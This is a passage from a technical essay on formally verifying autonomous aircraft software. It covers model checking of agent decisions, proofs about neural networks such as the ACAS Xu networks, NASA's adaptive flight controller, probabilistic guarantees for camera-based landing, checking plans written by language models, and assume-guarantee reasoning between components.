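The property is that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in the emergency-avoid phase. When the agent polls the detect-and-avoid sensor while cruising, the checker tries both replies, "nothing" and "intruder". On the intruder branch, the agent adds the belief and the checker follows every possible continuation. A run in which the agent got stuck waiting for another subsystem, or kept polling forever without changing phase, would be a counterexample, but the checker found none.

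Webster and colleagues used this same formula for three rules. The first requires an aircraft to turn right when meeting another head-on. The second makes the commander responsible for taking all possible measures to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. The third forbids flying so close to another aircraft that there is a danger of collision. They argue that one formula covers all three because selecting the emergency-avoid phase is all the agent can do to avoid a collision. The planner then calculates a route to the right around the intruder, and the flight controls follow it.

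That is a fair account of the agent's share of the work, but the formula contains no right turn, distance or second aircraft, so it would still be true if the planner produced a left turn. The belief in its second half is closer to a record of the agent's own choice than to an observation, because the agent adds that belief when it changes phase. In the 2011 version, the agent had to believe that its direction was "right". By 2014 the planner chose the direction instead, so a proof about the agent alone no longer covered that choice.

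The formula also sets no time limit. The survey aircraft would meet oncoming traffic in 50 seconds, but an agent that changed phase after 60 seconds would still satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues suggest that a model checker with real-time capabilities, such as Uppaal, could handle requirements like "within 5 seconds".

The checks also assumed perfect sensors. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues on the 2011 study, used a probabilistic checker to relax this assumption for a simpler agent. With a sensor that recognised 95 per cent of head-on approaches, the agent behaved correctly from start to finish in only 87 per cent of runs. The figure is probably lower than 95 because a run can include several encounters, and one miss is enough to violate a property that must always hold.

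### The 500-foot rule

The agent's beliefs in these checks contained no numbers, though some rules include them. The Rules of the Air forbid flying within 500 feet (about 152 metres) of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the researchers applied the same limit to other aircraft. Their first formula for this limit relied on the sensor and again covered only the agent's response: if the agent believes the sensor has raised a 500-foot alert in flight, it will eventually enter the emergency-avoid phase.

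To reason about the distance itself, the researchers built a simple physical model of headings, speeds and positions, and kept only the plans the agent needed for avoidance. In the model, an intruder flew straight at the aircraft at the same altitude and never changed course. The new property was □ ¬B(separation unsafe), which means that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. The agent gains this belief if and only if the distance falls below 500 feet, so in this model the property holds only if the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart.

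The researchers varied the range at which the sensor detects the intruder from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in 1-metre steps. When the program runs normally, the line of code that sets the range picks a value at random. Under Agent JPF, the same line made the checker try all 1,001 values, and the property held for every one.

This is much closer to testing than the earlier checks were. Webster and colleagues concede that checking a single run could be called a test, but argue that it offers more because the checker examines every step and prints a trace of any failure. That is true, but the result still covers only one geometry with one intruder, and only the sensor range varies. Crossing traffic, a climbing intruder and a second intruder would each need new checks.

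Webster and colleagues compared the model with a more detailed flight simulator at the longest sensor range. The closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the model aircraft changed heading instantly, whereas the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding that turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the 500-foot property still held at every range. The model still overstated the separation by 109 feet, perhaps because it left out the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn. The paper gives separations only for the longest range. At the shortest, the aircraft starts its turn a kilometre later and passes closer, so an error of 109 feet matters more there.

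Adding physical detail can also make a check less thorough. If the model treats the sensor's output as a single yes or no, the checker tries both. But if the intruder never approaches head-on in a more realistic model, the sensor never reports "yes" and the checker never reaches the avoidance plans. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

### The error that simulation missed

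In 2011 the researchers tested the checker, Agent JPF, by planting a fault. They removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, so that near an aerodrome the agent would start to turn right to avoid an object and then turn left to navigate. Agent JPF found the fault, but an unplanted error reported in 2014 is better evidence of the method's value.

The property being checked was that the agent eventually deletes any belief it has about its fuel level. Otherwise an old reading could remain beside a new one, and the agent might approve a route it did not have enough fuel for. Agent JPF reported a failure after examining 28 states in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The trace ended with the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport, its mission over, and a fuel belief of 200 litres still in the agent's memory.

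The researchers first checked the plans for landing, where the agent had last asked for its fuel level, and found that those plans deleted the belief correctly. They then found that the agent received a fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two. The missing deletion belonged at the start, when the agent was planning how to taxi out. They added one deed to one plan and ran the checker again. It found no error after exploring 365 states in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds. Confirming a property can take longer than finding a fault, because the checker must examine every run instead of stopping at the first bad one.

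Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenario. It could have caught the error only if someone had thought to test an aircraft that was short of fuel near the end of its flight. Using the checker meant thinking of the property that old readings should be deleted, which was easier here because deleting them is good practice in any scenario. A regulator would still need evidence that Agent JPF is trustworthy, and Webster and colleagues accept that it would first have to go through a formal qualification process.

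### When good airmanship breaks a written rule

Suppose a survey aircraft meets another aircraft head-on, and the other aircraft drops its left wing. It is about to turn to its left, towards the survey aircraft's right. A pilot who follows the written rule and turns right will fly into its path, so the sensible response is to turn left.

In 2011, Webster and colleagues gave their agent plans for this case. The sensor now reported the other aircraft's apparent intention, and the agent turned left if the other aircraft was going left. Because the agent could now break the written rule, the researchers replaced the original formula with three new ones. The agent satisfied all three, which required it to turn right if the other aircraft intended to go right, left if it intended to go left, and right if its intention was unknown.

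The new formulas are reasonable, but the checker could not have shown that. It can only show that a program meets a formula. Pilots and regulators are needed to judge whether the formula describes good flying, which is called validation. Engineers who rewrite a requirement to suit their program may be correcting the requirement or excusing a fault, and the checker will report success either way.

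Webster and colleagues argue that many written rules have an unstated exception, "unless this would be dangerous". Adding that exception to a formula as something the agent believes would weaken the proof, because an agent that wrongly believed a right turn was dangerous could turn left into traffic and still satisfy the formula. Rules can also conflict. Aircraft near an aerodrome should turn left, for example, but aircraft meeting head-on should turn right. The researchers had to decide for themselves which rule took priority, and their formula for the SPIN checker made an exception to the left-turn rule when an object was approaching.

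Writing out the whole rulebook would be a large job, because it runs to about 15,000 words and relies on notions such as likelihood and the other pilot's intention. One rule requires an aircraft to clear the landing area as soon as possible after landing, and neither "always" nor "eventually" expresses "as soon as possible". A small slip can also change a formula's meaning. In the longer 2011 report, the printed Gwendolen formula for taxi clearance contains an extra "not", so a taxiing agent must lack the belief that it has clearance. This is presumably a misprint, since the conference paper omits the "not", but a checker would accept either version as a valid formula.

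Automatic translation does not yet solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying plans made by language-model agents, found that programs that translate ordinary language into formulas usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. A proof based on such a formula can give false assurance. An advantage of the older Liverpool approach is that its formulas are short enough for a pilot to question. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they meant.

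### Checking against a changing environment

A proof about an agent also depends on which events the model allows. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2022), Archibald, Calder and colleagues argued that most earlier methods examined an agent in only some of the environments it might meet. They defined the environment as a separate state machine that can change with each cycle in which the agent senses, decides and acts. Their example was a drone that searches an area, returns to base when it finds something, and parks in harsh weather. In the model, the weather could turn harsh and an object could appear at any time.

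The property required that the drone never return to base in harsh weather. The original design violated it in two ways. If an object appeared while the drone was still dealing with bad weather, the search goal succeeded at once and the drone set off for base. If the weather turned bad just after the drone detected an object, nothing in the plans stopped the return. The researchers added a weather condition to the search goal and gave the return its own goal structure. The corrected design satisfied the property, and its model had 282 states, up from 167.

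Both designs failed another property, that the drone eventually finishes its task, because it might never find anything or the weather might turn harsh every time it was about to move. This failure is due more to the environment than to the agent, which could satisfy the property only by giving up or by flying in a storm. The model also treats the return to base as a single action, so it cannot represent a storm that begins halfway home.

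*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a BDI agent that acts as a robot's safety function. The researchers used Agent JPF to check the agent against formal safety requirements. Because the agent only has to keep the robot safe, it needs fewer plans than one that runs a whole mission, which should help to limit the state explosion.

Another way to avoid the state explosion is to prove properties without enumerating states. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) considers tools such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean, which check each step of a mathematical proof. A single proof can cover infinitely many states, for example every sensor range between two limits instead of 1,001 of them. Before applying these tools to a program in an agent language, engineers would have to define mathematically what every construct in the language does, as Archibald and colleagues did for the language they used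 for their drone.

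## Proving what a learned component will do

A neural network is a mathematical function, so a computer can sometimes prove that its output stays within limits for every input in some range, even though the network has no beliefs or plans for a model checker to step through. The network's job determines what the proof must cover.

| Learned component | Example | What a proof would have to cover |
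|---|---|---|
| A network that adapts in flight | a controller that compensates for a jammed control surface | every version of the network that learning could produce |
| A network that compresses a decision table | a collision-avoidance system that advises turns | every combination of a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed |
| A network that reads camera images | a landing system that finds the runway | every image the camera could take in the operating domain |
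| A language model that plans | a program that turns a written order into a route | every order and situation it could receive, and every plan it could write in reply |

### A network that kept learning in flight

In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn during flight on a heavily modified F-15 with a pilot on board. The network was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one surface frozen, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft.

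The controller compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model, a formula for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the stick. Conventional feedback removed part of the difference, and the neural network added a further correction:

correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each b is an input built from sensor readings and control commands, and each w is an adjustable weight. Roll, pitch and yaw had separate networks. The software changed each weight 80 times a second, based on the remaining error and the matching input, without needing to identify what had failed. A damping term restrained the weight's growth.

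The network mostly learned links between roll and pitch that an undamaged aircraft does not need. In one test the learned weights made the pitch response quicker and cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But two pilots who flew in formation with another aircraft found no consistent improvement. They rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. One of them rated precise tracking with the frozen stabilator at 3 or 4 without adaptation, but with adaptation he gave roll control a 7 in two of three tests because the aircraft rocked from side to side as he corrected it.

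Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to one weight in the pitch network. According to their model of the aircraft, a larger value for a weight in the roll network would have stopped it. The network never made that change because the designers had set it to ignore errors below a threshold, and the roll errors stayed below it even while the aircraft rocked. They had chosen thresholds equal to 120 per cent of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

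Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that a Lyapunov proof guarantees limits on the design's tracking error and weights. Such a proof uses a quantity, similar to energy, that must fall whenever the error or the weights become too large. This rules out runaway learning, but the limits may be loose. A steady side-to-side oscillation stays within them, so the proof is compatible with the pilot's rating of 7.

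The proof also covered only the learning algorithm, and NASA ran the network on a single research processor with no backup. The engineers worried most about a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface hard in one direction and holds it there. Their first monitor returned the aircraft to conventional control whenever a quantity such as acceleration or roll rate left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

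The engineers then added a "floating limiter", a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could follow, but the window moved slowly. A command that kept moving in one direction reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the network's learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a quarter of a second, or a tenth of a second in pitch, the aircraft returned to conventional control. In the same simulated hardover, the peak was now about 2.3 g.

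To test the limiter, the engineers inserted a hardover at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly conditions in which the predicted load exceeded 80 per cent of the design limit, unless further analysis attributed the high load to the simulated stick movements. During flights, control-room staff watched the network's weights on a display. Larson and colleagues also describe drawbacks of the limiter. The pilot could pull the stick back no faster than the window drifted, and in a few simulated cases the limiter switched the network off almost at once.

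The case for flying this network therefore depended mainly on the limiter, the conventional controller and the pilot. That was reasonable for a research flight, but it does not show whether an adaptive network could be trusted when the conventional controller can no longer fly the damaged aircraft, which is when the network would be most useful.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advisory for a very large number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which together needed less than 3 megabytes.

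Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

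Engineers tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and others have used stress testing to search for its failures. Neither method can rule out a bad advisory for an untested input, but a proof that covers the whole range of inputs can.

Each network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total x through the function

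ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

If a neuron's input is positive, the neuron is active and passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on zero. Once you know which neurons are active, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

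### One property on two neurons

A toy network from Katz and colleagues shows the method. It has one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose x is an intruder's distance in kilometres to the right of the aircraft's nose, with negative values for the left. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A solver searches for a violation, an x in that range that makes y greater than 1.

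| First neuron | Second neuron | What this requires of x | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x is between 0 and 1 | y = x | no |
| inactive | active | x is between −1 and 0 | y = −x | no |
| active | active | x is 0 | y = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x is 0 | y = 0 | no |

No case contains a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If the range ran from −2 to 1 instead, the second case would allow x = −1.5 and y = 1.5, and the solver would report that as a counterexample.

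Reluplex avoids most of this splitting into cases. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output values to be inconsistent, tries to correct them, and splits the neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five failed corrections. Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every value starts at 0, so y is too small. The solver raises it to 0.5.
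2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5 as well.
3. The first neuron now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible. The solver raises the input to 0.5, which means x = 0.5.
4. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, so its output is 0, as it should be. Everything agrees, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

In a small worked example, the solver never had to split a neuron, which means treating its active and inactive states as separate cases. On the real networks, it split some neurons but also kept narrowing the range of values each neuron could take. If a neuron's input can only be positive, the neuron must be active and doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled the state of all the others.

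### What the solver proved, and how long it took

Katz and colleagues tried ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on a single one. These seven show the range of results:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
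| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | each proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
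| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | undecided for the 1 network tested | ran out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The last result exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The researchers decided that the 35 failures of the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The solver could show that the networks failed the requirement but not whether the requirement was a good one, as with the right-of-way rules for the Liverpool agent.

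Katz and colleagues also checked at five encounters whether changing any of the inputs by up to a given amount could alter the advisory. A change of 0.05 was enough at one encounter, but a change of 0.025 was not enough at any of the five. Such proofs are useful because sensor readings can be wrong, but each one covers only inputs close to those of a single encounter.

### Neural-network verification in 2026

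Solvers now take less than two minutes to settle questions that took hours or went unsolved in 2017, partly because the newer programs run on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report tests of 13 programs on the same ten ACAS Xu properties in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The properties make 186 problems across the 45 networks, and each program had 116 seconds per problem. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

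Most of the leading programs calculate a range that must contain each neuron's value, carry the ranges forward through the network, and check whether the output's range rules out a violation. If the output's range is too wide to tell, they divide the problem into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

A regulator would also ask whether the verifier is correct. On the competition's main set of problems, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. One unfinished new entry made 955 such errors, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the overall winner made one. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding program, Claude Code.

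Some errors come from arithmetic, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact while computers round them. A network running on an aircraft may therefore differ very slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a limit may count as valid on one machine and invalid on another. The organisers hope eventually to require each positive answer to come with a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. This would matter a great deal for certification, because engineers would have to trust only the simpler program.

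Network size also remains a limit. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. On image-recognition networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best program settled 160 of 200 problems, and on a set the organisers chose for difficulty, it settled 38 of 60. Settling a problem meant determining only whether tiny changes to one particular picture could alter the network's answer.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

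None of the ACAS Xu properties above refers to a collision. Suppose a network alternated every second between "strong left" and "strong right" with an intruder straight ahead. Every advisory would satisfy the property forbidding "clear of conflict", yet the aircraft would weave along its original course into the intruder.

To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the closed loop. The network's advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the distances and angles that the network receives as its next inputs. The advisory also helps to select which of the 45 networks is used next. Katz and colleagues left this analysis as a next step. They suggested combining their solver with an earlier analysis of a related, table-based system, which looked for regions from which no collision could follow.

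Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the closed loop for the prototype ACAS Xu networks in 2022, working backwards from states in which the aircraft collide. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight. Even with these favourable assumptions, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The proofs from 2017 remain correct, but they cover narrower questions.

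Another way to reason about a closed loop is to find a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or more, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

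The third condition lets B fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so B never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Take a drone that must stay at least 150 metres from a mast. Let d be its distance in metres and v its closing speed in metres per second, and suppose for simplicity that it can change speed instantly. Choose B = d − 150 and α(B) = 0.1B. Since d shrinks at the rate v, the third condition becomes

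v ≤ 0.1 (d − 150).

The drone may approach at up to 50 metres per second when it is 650 metres away and up to 10 metres per second when it is 250 metres away, and it must stop approaching at 150 metres. If a neural network chooses the speed, a solver can search for any distance at which the network breaks this rule. The certificate reduces a question about an entire flight to one about the network at a single moment, which solvers can answer.

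Finding a certificate for a real aircraft is much harder, and researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, each combining a certificate, a controller and a model of the controlled system, with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12, and the certificate was valid in only six.

Checking a certificate becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. If a check needs 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Henzinger and colleagues point out that most of this work is wasted, because each journey passes through only a tiny part of the space. They propose checking the certificate during operation instead. At each observation, a monitor calculates where the system could be within a short time and verifies the certificate for that region alone. If the check fails,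 the monitor warns early enough for a fallback to take over.

They tried this in a simulation of one satellite approaching another and found that it added little computing load. The guarantee holds only if each check finishes before the next observation. With an aircraft, the operator would learn of a faulty certificate only in flight, and so would need a safe manoeuvre ready at every moment.

Closed-loop proofs also depend on the model of the aircraft. The α,β-CROWN team proposed another set of competition problems, about a quadrotor drone, and replaced the drone's equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them, so that solvers would only have to handle ReLU functions. A proof about that system applies to the approximate drone, and someone still has to show how much the real drone differs from it.

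### Why "there is a runway in this image" is hard to prove

A property must be written as inequalities before a solver can check it. That is easy for ACAS Xu, where "the intruder is near and to the left" is a range of distances and a range of angles. It is harder for a runway detector, whose inputs are pixels, because nobody can write down which pixel values make up a runway.

Researchers have therefore proved weaker statements, most commonly that if a network classifies a given image correctly, it will still do so when each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. Durand and colleagues, who proposed tracing training data instead of parameters, object that pixel noise can represent some sensor faults but not changes in brightness, colour saturation or scale, which are much more typical of a real approach.

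Camera movement is another such change, and solvers can handle only very small movements. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tests object recognition by indoor robots while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft on approach at 50 metres per second covers that distance in 0.2 microseconds.

Researchers have found a way to describe the inputs for taxiing with fewer numbers. The competition reported by Ladner and colleagues includes a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its developers trained a second network to generate images of the taxiway and joined the two. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A solver can check whole ranges of these inputs, and the task in the competition is to determine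 whether the steering command always stays close to that of a simpler, linear controller.

Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce, but no others. If the generator learned from images of dry concrete in daylight, it may be unable to produce a wet taxiway reflecting the sun, and the proof would not cover those conditions. The two extra numbers have no defined meaning, so nobody can tell from them which weather the proof covers. Engineers have also put monitors around taxiing networks, which suggests that they do not fully trust the networks alone.

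### Statistical guarantees for cameras

Durand and colleagues (2023), using camera-based landing as their example, estimate how often a network fails instead of trying to prove what it will do. They argue that formal verifiers are too slow for realistic networks, and that regulators should treat the network as a black box, much as they treat hardware that has passed its tests. Verifiers have become faster since then, but there is still no specification to check the network against.

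In their method, the applicant first lists the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, such as locations, weather, times of day and runway types, and the expected share of each. The test images must follow the same shares. Rare cases need extra tests, and the engineers weight the results by how often they expect each case to occur in service.

The shares matter as much as the network. Suppose it misses the runway once in 100,000 approaches in ordinary light and once in 1,000 with a low sun ahead. If 1 per cent of approaches have a low sun, the overall rate is

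0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002,

or about one in 50,000. That meets the requirement in their example, which was one in 10,000. If the operator moves to an airfield where 20 per cent of approaches face a low sun, the rate rises to about one in 4,800 and the same network fails.

The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,600 in a two-minute approach, but they show the same runway in the same weather. Counting them as 3,600 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Artificial images can fill gaps in the test data, though Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator that produces them.

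In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use a three-step method to try to measure how a change in surroundings affects a guarantee.

1. They record how often the vision network's estimates are right or wrong in each situation, and express each probability as a range. If an estimate is right in 970 of 1,000 trials, for example, the range might be 96 to 98 per cent.
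2. A probabilistic model checker combines these ranges with the known controller and equations of motion. It calculates the lowest probability of a safe run that is consistent with all the ranges.
3. They collect data in the new surroundings and calculate the probability that the true error rates there still lie within the original ranges.

The result is a guarantee with two numbers, such as "with 90 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of runs in the new place are safe". The original ranges also have their own confidence level, because they come from a limited sample. If a new airfield looks very different, the confidence falls far below 90 per cent while the 99 per cent figure stays the same, so the operator can see that the old evidence no longer applies.

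This is more honest than giving a single figure without saying that it holds only if nothing has changed. But it still requires data from the new place before the aircraft relies on the guarantee, and the third step also depends on the engineers' prior assumptions about the error rates. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The car's state has only two variables, position and speed. An aircraft on approach has many more, and each needs enough data to keep its ranges narrow.

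### Language models that plan

A language model can turn an order such as "survey the north field and keep away from the village" into a route. Nobody could list all the orders it might receive, and the same order can produce different plans. The network is also far larger than those in the ACAS Xu proofs. Even a perfect solver could not prove that a plan carries out an order as intended, because no formula expresses that property.

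In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) accept that directly proving what a learned component will do is very difficult, and they recommend designing the rest of the system so that such proof is not needed. In their design, the language model never controls the aircraft directly. It outputs a proposal in a fixed format, and separate software checks the proposal wherever engineers can state what counts as correct.

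For the survey aircraft, the format might be a list of waypoints. A conventional program could then confirm that the route stays inside the boundary, clears the terrain and leaves enough fuel to return. Engineers can verify requirements like these by established methods, and the proof would not have to involve the language model.

Zheng and colleagues want the format to define units, coordinate systems, the period for which a statement is valid, and how uncertain it is. If a planner gives a height of 120 in feet and the checker reads it as metres, the checker approves the plan as 120 metres above the ground, but the aircraft flies at 37 metres. They also want components to be able to report "unknown", so that later software does not treat a guess as a fact.

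This arrangement depends almost entirely on the checker for safety. Suppose a language model writes plans for one-hour missions, and one plan in 100 would destroy the aircraft. To reduce the risk to one in a billion per hour, the checker would have to catch all but one in 10 million of those fatal plans. A simple geometric check might achieve that for terrain and boundaries, because a program can compare every point of the route with a map.

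The checker cannot catch mistakes about meaning. A route over the south field may satisfy every limit on height, fuel and distance even if the order meant a different field. Engineers could ask another language model to translate the order into a formula and check the plan against it, but the survey of language-model planning found that such translations often get the meaning wrong. The checker also relies on the same information about the world as the planner. If the map leaves out a new mast and the camera network misses it, a route that has passed every check can still lead into it.

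## Why verified parts do not make a verified aircraft

A proof about one part of an aircraft nearly always depends on something the other parts supply. The Liverpool agent's collision-avoidance proof depended on the sensor's reports being true, and a program that checks routes against a map depends on the map being complete. So engineers can prove every part correct and still have an unsafe aircraft. One part may not supply what another part's proof depends on, or two parts may respond to the same danger in incompatible ways.

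### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers join separate proofs by assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that a part delivers a guarantee G provided that its surroundings deliver an assumption A, which they write as A → G. For two parts in a chain, the argument is

A₁ → G₁, G₁ → A₂, A₂ → G₂, therefore A₁ → G₂.

Checking each part separately saves a great deal of work. Two programs with 1,000 states each can have a million states in combination, but engineers using this method check only 2,000. The weak point is the middle step, that the first part's guarantee implies the second part's assumption (G₁ → A₂), because neither part's proof covers it.

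Suppose the survey aircraft has a weaker radar that detects oncoming traffic at 2 kilometres instead of 5. Both aircraft fly at 50 metres per second, so they would meet 20 seconds after detection. They must pass at least 150 metres apart.

| Part | What its proof assumes | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detect-and-avoid sensor | the other aircraft reflects enough radar energy | a report while the aircraft are still 2,000 metres apart |
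| Agent | the report is true and arrives in time | a decision to turn right within 2 seconds |
| Route planner | the reported position is current, and the aircraft can turn at 4 degrees per second | a safe heading within 5 seconds |
| Flight control | the heading is one the aircraft can fly | the start of the turn within 2 seconds |

If the aircraft banks at once, a 30-degree turn must begin while the two aircraft are at least 950 metres apart to give 150 metres of separation. The agent, planner and flight control may together take 9 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 900 metres to 1,100 metres. The turn then begins, and the aircraft pass about 190 metres apart.

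If the radar reports three seconds late, the turn begins at 800 metres and the aircraft pass about 110 metres apart. The agent, planner and flight control have all met their deadlines, and the agent's collision-avoidance formula is still true because it sets no time limit. If the late report still gives the distance as 2,000 metres, the planner has no reason to choose a sharper turn.

A time stamp on each report would let the planner allow for the delay, but the planner's proof would then have to cover old reports as well as fresh ones. The planner and the radar can also depend on each other. If the radar's guarantee holds only in level flight, it does not cover the next report, which the radar makes during the avoidance turn.

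### Checking the decision apart from the physics

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, split the proof at the boundary between the agent and the physical world. They proved that the agent never believes something bad is happening, not that nothing bad ever happens. They read the software that turns sensor values into beliefs and listed every belief it could produce. The model checker then tried combinations of these beliefs, however unlikely. They added assumptions about the real world afterwards, as separate logical statements.

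Their simplest example is a robot searching a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and movements are correct and that the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption. A simulator could easily include such an assumption, and a regulator might never notice it.

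The researchers also checked a satellite controller that had already been through simulation and hardware tests. The check showed that the controller lacked plans for rapid changes, such as a thruster that fails again just after a repair. After adding these plans, the researchers could prove that, despite a fault in one thruster, the agent eventually believes the satellite is holding its position. The proof assumed, among other things, that after switching the fuel line the agent comes to believe the thruster works again. To conclude that the satellite really is in position, engineers would also have to show that its sensors are right. The researchers could not check the same property with three thrusters because the problem was too large.

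Their cruise-control example joins two teams' proofs. Another team had proved that cars in a lane don't collide if each accelerates only when the gap ahead is safe. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. The combined argument takes on trust that the sensors are right and that other software calculates "safe" correctly. For a car at speed v with maximum acceleration A, braking b and reaction time ε, the distance needed to stop is

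v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The 2013 paper omits the term εv from this formula, which accounts for the distance the car travels at its current speed during the reaction time. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 5, the full formula gives a minimum gap of 43 metres, while the printed one gives 1.4 metres. The omission is presumably a misprint, but the proof about the agent would be equally valid with either version.

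Timing is another gap between the two proofs. The collision proof requires every car to react within ε, but the agent's checker treats reasoning as instantaneous, so someone still has to show that the agent reacts in time. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), on convoys of road vehicles, checks the timing of the whole system, but it replaces the agent with a simple model of its inputs and outputs in which reasoning also takes no time. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a separate analysis of the vehicles' positions. It divides the work this way because verifying a whole system at once is often infeasible, and an aircraft is unlikely to be easier to verify than a convoy.

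### Verified algorithms in ICAROUS

ICAROUS is NASA's prototype software for autonomous uncrewed aircraft. It uses formally verified algorithms for avoiding traffic and staying within airspace boundaries, but the software that coordinates its modules had errors.

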